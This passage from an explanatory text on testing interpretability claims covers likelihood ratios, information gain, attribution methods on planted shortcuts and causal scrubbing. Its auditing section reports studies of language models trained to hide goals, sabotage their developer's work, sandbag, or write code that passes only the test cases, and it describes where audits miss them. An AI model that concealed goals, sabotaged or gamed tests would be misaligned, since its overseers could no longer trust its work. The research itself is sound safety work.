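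A model that predicts its own behaviour well might be using information about its internal state that other models lack, or only general patterns in the training examples. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, and then did the same with Llama's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so there was no sign that either used such information.

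A stricter control would compare two explanations that contain the same general information but name different causes. For randomNum, both could include the fact that Gemma often gets the function's range wrong, but the first would give the parameter names as the cause and the second the surrounding code. Renaming the parameters nearly eliminated the error, while removing the surrounding code left it at about 93%. Someone who believed the first explanation would predict both results correctly, and someone who believed the second would get both wrong.

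## Designing tests that tell hypotheses apart

The two explanations of the randomNum error predicted opposite results for the same edits, so rerunning Gemma was enough to choose between them. Researchers can look for such disagreements before they collect results. They can also test how well a method separates two hypotheses by trying it on networks whose properties they already know.

### Writing down the predictions first

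A researcher who wants a result that favours one hypothesis over another can work in this order:

1. State the claim and list its live rivals, meaning the other accounts that existing evidence has not excluded.
2. Write down how probable each possible result would be under each account.
3. Choose the measurement on which these predictions differ most.
4. Decide how to read the result before seeing it.
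5. Run the test and report the result, whichever account it favours.

The fourth step matters because results are rarely a plain yes or no. "The map marks the lungs" could mean that the highest-scoring pixel lies over the lungs, or that at least half of the total score does. An engineer who picks the definition after seeing the map can often find one under which it marks the lungs. This makes a "lungs" reading more common for both kinds of network, which pushes its likelihood ratio towards 1.

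Leavitt and Morcos asked for something similar in 2020. They complained that much interpretability research builds intuition with pictures and never states a hypothesis that could turn out false. In 2026, Lee and colleagues applied the same demand to attempts to repair a network by changing an internal feature. They say the feature has to behave like a stable part, changing it has to have predictable effects, and the criteria for success or failure have to be clear. They think many current claims fall short. In one case they cite, researchers found a "refusal" feature using text formatted as chat, but it did not generalize to web text.

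### Expected information gain

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a result, but choosing a measurement requires a score for a test that nobody has run yet. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed one in 1956. It uses the entropy of a probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, and 0 when p is 0 or 100%. The expected information gain of a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it:

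expected information gain = H(prior) − Σ_x Pr(x) × H(probability after result x)

For the two invented tests in the X-ray example, the rival hypotheses predict nearly the same saliency map but very different results from erasing the tag. The engineer starts with a 20% probability that the network uses the tag, so the initial uncertainty is 0.722 bits.

| Result | Probability of this result | Probability of the tag hypothesis afterwards | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
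|---|---|---|---|
| Map marks the lungs | 0.89 | 19% | 0.704 |
| Map does not mark the lungs | 0.11 | 27% | 0.845 |
| Prediction flips when the tag is gone | 0.20 | 80% | 0.722 |
| Prediction does not flip | 0.80 | 5% | 0.286 |

The average remaining uncertainty is 0.719 bits after the map and 0.374 bits after the erasure test. The expected gains are therefore about 0.003 and 0.348 bits, so the erasure test should provide more than 120 times as much information. If the rival hypotheses had made identical predictions about the map, its expected gain would have been zero.

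A flipped prediction changes which hypothesis the engineer favours but leaves the engineer just as uncertain, because 80% is as far from certainty as 20%. All of the average reduction in uncertainty therefore comes from the cases in which the prediction doesn't flip. No test here can have an expected gain above 0.722 bits, which is the engineer's total uncertainty before the test. Weight of evidence is also measured in bits, but it has no upper limit.

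The gain depends on the prior, but different priors often lead to the same choice of test. Someone who thought the tag and the lungs equally likely would calculate gains of 0.004 and 0.48 bits and still choose the same test. The formula also works for more than two rival hypotheses, unlike a single likelihood ratio. But it can't account for a hypothesis that nobody has listed, and it doesn't include the resources a test requires.

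### Counting flags on planted and clean networks

In practice, an engineer would have to estimate the probabilities in that table. Suppose the engineer trains 40 networks separately. In the training data for 20 of them, the tag appears almost only on pneumonia X-rays, so these networks learn to rely on it. For the other 20, the tag is equally common on X-rays of sick and healthy patients. A colleague who doesn't know which networks are which applies the method to all 40 and flags those that seem to use the tag.

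If the colleague flags 18 of the 20 planted networks and 12 of the 20 clean ones, then

likelihood ratio of a flag = (18/20) / (12/20) = 1.5

likelihood ratio of no flag = (2/20) / (8/20) = 0.25

This method catches 90% of shortcuts, but if the probability of a shortcut was 50% before the test, a flag should raise it only to 60%. The absence of a flag is stronger evidence and should lower the probability to 20%.

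Twenty networks of each kind leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard error of the logarithm of the first ratio is approximately

√(1/18 − 1/20 + 1/12 − 1/20) ≈ 0.20

which gives a 95% range of about 1.02 to 2.2. The range for the second ratio is about 0.06 to 1.03. With 200 networks of each kind and the same rates, the range for a flag would shrink to about 1.3 to 1.7.

A perfect record on clean networks can also mislead. If the colleague had flagged none of the 20, the estimated ratio would be infinite, but a method with a 14% false alarm rate would still produce that record about one time in twenty. With a sensitivity of 0.9, such a method would have a ratio of only about 6.5. To show that a flag has a ratio of at least 100, the colleague would have to test about 330 clean networks without a false alarm.

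Twenty maps from one network can't replace tests on twenty networks, for the same reason that a hundred similar maps added so little. The clean networks should also go through the same kind of training as the planted ones, but without planting the property. Otherwise the method may detect the extra training instead of the property.

### Attribution methods on planted shortcuts

Attribution maps often mark a planted shortcut when researchers know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a classifier on photographs in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The classifier was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, so it had learned the shortcut. The maps from 15 attribution methods matched the expected map of the background well, with structural similarities of 0.78 to 0.98.

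This measures sensitivity, so it doesn't show whether the maps would also mark a shortcut that the network ignores. A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), compared networks that relied on a hospital tag or other artificial signal with networks that did not. The researchers checked each network by adding the signal to new images. A network counted as relying on the signal if its prediction switched to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

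They then drew maps of images containing the tag, and measured how closely each resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses the tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores it | Dog photographs, network uses the tag | Dog photographs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
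| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided Backpropagation has the highest scores for networks that use the tag, so it would rank first in a test that included only those networks. But on dog photographs, its score is almost as high when the network ignores the tag. The plain gradient's score is even slightly higher for the network that ignores it. These scores are averages, so they don't give a likelihood ratio, but they show why a marked tag is weak evidence that a network uses it.

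Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at images that contain it. In the 2022 study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Those who knew nothing about possible shortcuts gave a classifier that relied on one a median rating of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. Even among people warned about the shortcuts, only those using TCAV clearly rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples, so the user has to suspect the right concept first.

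Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, all on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a classifier to identify a network's group from its explanations, and tested it on 30 unseen networks of each kind. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate on one set of pictures and 99% to 100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. It even succeeded on images without the shortcut, whose maps looked normal to a person.

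This scoring method is closely related to expected information gain. If the two kinds of network were equally common, a perfect classifier's average loss would be 1 bit minus the information gained from seeing one explanation. Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy because their classifiers were rarely good enough for that calculation. Accuracy also reveals useless explanations. On one of the 2022 study's similarity measures, ideal artificial heatmaps scored 0.991 and pure noise scored 0.996, whereas Cardozo and colleagues' classifier was 82% accurate on the ideal maps and 51% on the noise. But the classifier was trained on 140 labelled networks, half of which had the shortcut it was meant to detect, and an engineer facing an unknown shortcut has no such training set.

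Researchers can also test attribution methods by planting a trigger, a feature that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers. For example, a smiley-face sticker on any photograph made the network answer "bullfrog". They tried 16 attribution methods on images containing such stickers and measured the correlation between each attribution map and the sticker's position. Most methods did not clearly outperform a simple edge detector.

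They also tested nine methods that construct images to push the network towards a chosen class, and so don't need images containing the trigger. A thousand participants looked at the results and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. No single method led them to the right one more than half the time on average, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture.

A participant who picks the right trigger from eight options only half the time still provides useful evidence. If mistakes fell evenly on the other seven, each choice would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / (0.5/7) = 7 in favour of the chosen trigger over any particular alternative. The methods did worse than this, though, and a real investigator has no list that is sure to include the answer. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) also compared normal networks with deliberately abnormal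 ones, and found that visualizations revealed stark abnormalities but often missed subtle ones.

### Auditing language models for planted goals

An alignment audit looks for unwanted goals or habits in a language model. Researchers can test auditors by training models to have a goal and hide it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that found one such goal in 13% of its attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. A second agent wrote tests for behaviours the researchers named, and 88% of its runs correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

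In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

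The sparse autoencoder helped substantially in one case, raising the number of runs in which the agent found a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. But the target was one of 12 models the researchers had also used to develop their tools, and two tools that needed no access to the model's internals succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rate measures sensitivity. An agent that knew the 14 behaviours and always listed the same ten would succeed on 71% of the models without examining any. False alarms can also be common. One tool steered models towards honesty, which often produced confessions to faults they didn't have. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3% because it followed these false leads.

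Researchers could still use the benchmark to measure a false alarm rate, because each model lacks 13 of the 14 behaviours. They could measure how often the agent lists flattery for models trained to flatter and how often it lists flattery for the others. Dividing the first rate by the second would give the likelihood ratio for a report of flattery.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and kept two benign versions for comparison. A researcher who didn't know which were which read an automated agent's reports and conversations, and classified all five correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. But two benign models provide very little evidence about the rate of false alarms. An auditor who wrongly accused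 three-quarters of benign models would still clear both of them about 6% of the time.

The automated agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. The average scores of the other two did not stand out from those of the benign versions, because the benign versions also behaved worse than Anthropic's public model. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three if the comparison had been with the public model. But the benign versions would have stood out in that comparison too, so the agent would have been partly detecting the effects of extra training, not just sabotage. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a related problem with models that hide their abilities. Further training restored their full performance every time, but it also improved benign models, which made it less reliable for detection.

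### Semantic match

Planted networks show how reliable a method is in general, but a researcher may also want to check an impression of a particular network formed from a few attribution maps. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) suggests rewriting the impression as a rule of the form "if A, then B". For a network that judges whether road scenes are dangerous, A might be "the image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing", and B might be "at least 80% of the attribution falls on the crossing". The researcher then checks whether B holds for every image that satisfies A.

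The simplest score is the share of these images that also satisfy B, but it treats a map with 79% of its attribution on the crossing the same as a map with 2%. Cinà and colleagues therefore choose a reference map that satisfies the rule and take the other maps' median distance from it. If the reference has 90% of its attribution on the crossing and another map has 60%, the distance is 0.3. A small median means most maps resemble one that fits the rule.

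A second score measures how well these distances separate maps that satisfy the rule from maps that don't. It is less useful because the same maps determine both the distances and the labels. In one experiment, a network had to judge whether a red shape was big or small. The rule "at least 10% of the attribution is on the red shape" and the rule "less than 5% is on the red shape, and the prediction is correct" both had high separation scores, although no map can satisfy both.

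Cinà and colleagues' most convincing experiment compared two question-answering models, one trained only on passages with the answer in the first sentence and the other on passages with answers throughout. For the biased model, most explanations were close to a reference that gave the first sentence at least half of the attribution. Explanations for the unbiased model varied much more. The rule was informative because the researchers also had a model for which it should fail. They acknowledge that the procedure assumes the attributions are reasonably faithful, so it can catch a researcher's wishful reading of an attribution map but can't detect when the map misrepresents the network.

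### Diagnosticity

Researchers often score an explanation's faithfulness by removing the words it ranks highest and measuring the effect on the output. Several metrics use this idea, and they can contradict each other. In an example from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022), one metric ranked LIME's explanation of a film review best out of four and another ranked it worst.

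To choose between metrics, they define the diagnosticity of a metric F as

D(F) = Pr(F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

where u and v are two explanations of the same prediction. The table gives averages over three datasets for classifiers based on BERT.

| Metric | What it measures | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | How far the predicted class's probability falls without the top-ranked words | 76.7% |
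| Sufficiency | How far it falls with only the top-ranked words | 73.6% |
| Monotonicity | Whether it rises as words return in order of importance | 73.3% |
| Fraction of tokens | How many top-ranked words have to go before the prediction flips | 67.6% |
| Correlation | Whether removing a more important word has a larger effect | 66.9% |
| Most informative token | Whether removing the top word flips the prediction | 8.1% |

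If a metric never produces ties, its ranking of two explanations has a likelihood ratio of D / (1 − D), which is about 3.3 for comprehensiveness. The last metric does produce ties, because removing any single word rarely flips a prediction, so its 8.1% doesn't mean that it usually ranks the worse explanation higher. To calculate the likelihood ratio of its rankings when there is no tie, we would also need to know how often it ranks the worse explanation higher.

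Calculating diagnosticity requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful. Chan and colleagues paired explanations from real methods, such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, with random scores, and assumed that the real ones were nearly always better. They prove that the error in measured diagnosticity is no larger than the probability that this assumption fails for a given pair. But that probability is unknown, and there are reasons, given in earlier sections, to doubt that it is always tiny. If the real method were better in only 80% of pairs and measured diagnosticity were 76.7%, the true value could be anywhere from 71% to 96%.

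Some of the real methods also work by removing words, so metrics based on removal may score them higher for that reason. Random scores are also easy to beat, because a metric that gave higher scores to explanations highlighting emotional words would do well on film reviews without depending on the model. Chan and colleagues suggest using simple models such as linear regression, whose correct explanations are known. Networks with planted shortcuts could serve the same purpose.

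### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test claims about a network's internal parts. Such a claim implies that certain differences between inputs don't matter to a component. If a component records only the tense of a sentence, researchers should be able to replace its activation with the one from any other sentence in the same tense without harming the network's performance. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the hypothesis allows, using randomly chosen inputs, and measures the share of performance that survives:

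(performance after the replacements − performance after random shuffling) / (original performance − performance after random shuffling)

In the two-pathway network, where either A or B is enough to produce the output, the false hypothesis that only A produces it passed the ablation test but fails causal scrubbing. The hypothesis implies that B's value can be replaced with its value from a random input without changing the output. The output is still correct when X is 1, but when X is 0, the replaced B is 1 half the time and the network wrongly outputs 1. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 75%. Random shuffling would give 50%, so only half of the accuracy above that baseline remains.

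Causal scrubbing can also pass false hypotheses. Suppose someone claims that A and B both copy X, and that the output is 1 only if both are 1. This hypothesis allows replacements only between inputs with the same X, and these replacements never change anything, so it scores 100%, just as the true hypothesis does. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 would refute it. Causal scrubbing makes only the changes that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant, so researchers also need to make changes that the hypothesis predicts will matter.

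A low score is usually better evidence against a hypothesis than a high score is for it. A vague hypothesis is tested less strictly because it allows fewer replacements. The claim that every component depends on every detail of the input allows none, so it scores 100%. A wrong hypothesis can also score well if its mistakes cancel. If it wrongly ignores one component that raises accuracy by five points and another that lowers it by five, average accuracy may not change. Comparing the outputs on each input would expose many of these cases.

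### Are planted properties too easy to find?

A ratio estimated from networks with planted faults may not apply to natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association, so real faults may be much harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues have a similar worry about language models, because narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations.

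Their own results show how much the method of planting matters. Agents succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged across tools, when models had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. They succeeded only 22.2% of the time when models had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger kind. Five tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group, but slightly lowered it for models with the stronger training.

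Planted properties can also be harder to find than natural ones, because these language models were trained to conceal theirs, while a pneumonia network that relies on a hospital tag was not. So we can't treat the planted result as an upper limit on how well a method will work. Researchers can plant the property in several ways and report a ratio for each. If the ratio stays near 1 in every version, there is little reason to trust the method on a natural network. If it varies widely, they should report the range.

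False alarms are also harder to count in natural models. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults that Llama already had, so an agent may correctly report a problem that nobody planted, even in a network labeled "clean" because it lacks the planted property.

### Exploring before testing

One objection is that researchers can't write down predictions until they have some idea of what a network might be doing, so demanding a test too early would prevent discoveries. The auditing studies support part of this. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often had the right evidence but did not reach the right hypothesis. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles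 and coding.

Auditing games measure how much a tool helps people think of new hypotheses, because they test the tool and its user together and score the answer at the end of an open-ended search. A likelihood ratio between two stated hypotheses doesn't measure this.

Researchers can explore to find a hypothesis, such as a label for a sparse autoencoder's feature, and then test it on data or models they set aside at the start.

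### Usefulness as the standard

Another objection is that explanations are for people, so researchers should measure whether they help people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested attribution methods by asking 1,150 participants to predict how image classifiers would behave. The methods helped in some tasks but not in others, and standard faithfulness metrics did not predict which methods would be useful.

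This result has at least two possible causes. The metrics may be poor measures of faithfulness, which would fit the modest diagnosticity scores. Or the maps may be faithful in ways that people can't use, which would fit the finding by Cardozo and colleagues that a trained classifier could detect shortcuts from maps that looked normal. Planted networks could help separate the two, because researchers could show participants explanations that are correct by construction. If these explanations helped participants but the metrics failed to rank them above false ones, the metrics would be poor measures of faithfulness.

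A claim that an explanation is useful also needs to be tested against rival hypotheses. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people judged whether dog classifiers were ready for sale, with the help of attribution maps. They firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrongly labelled photographs, but most gave its wrong predictions as their reason, so the rejection doesn't establish that the maps helped. In a separate test on birds and dogs, the maps for a training image looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. A comparison with a group that saw the predictions without maps would have shown how much the maps contributed.
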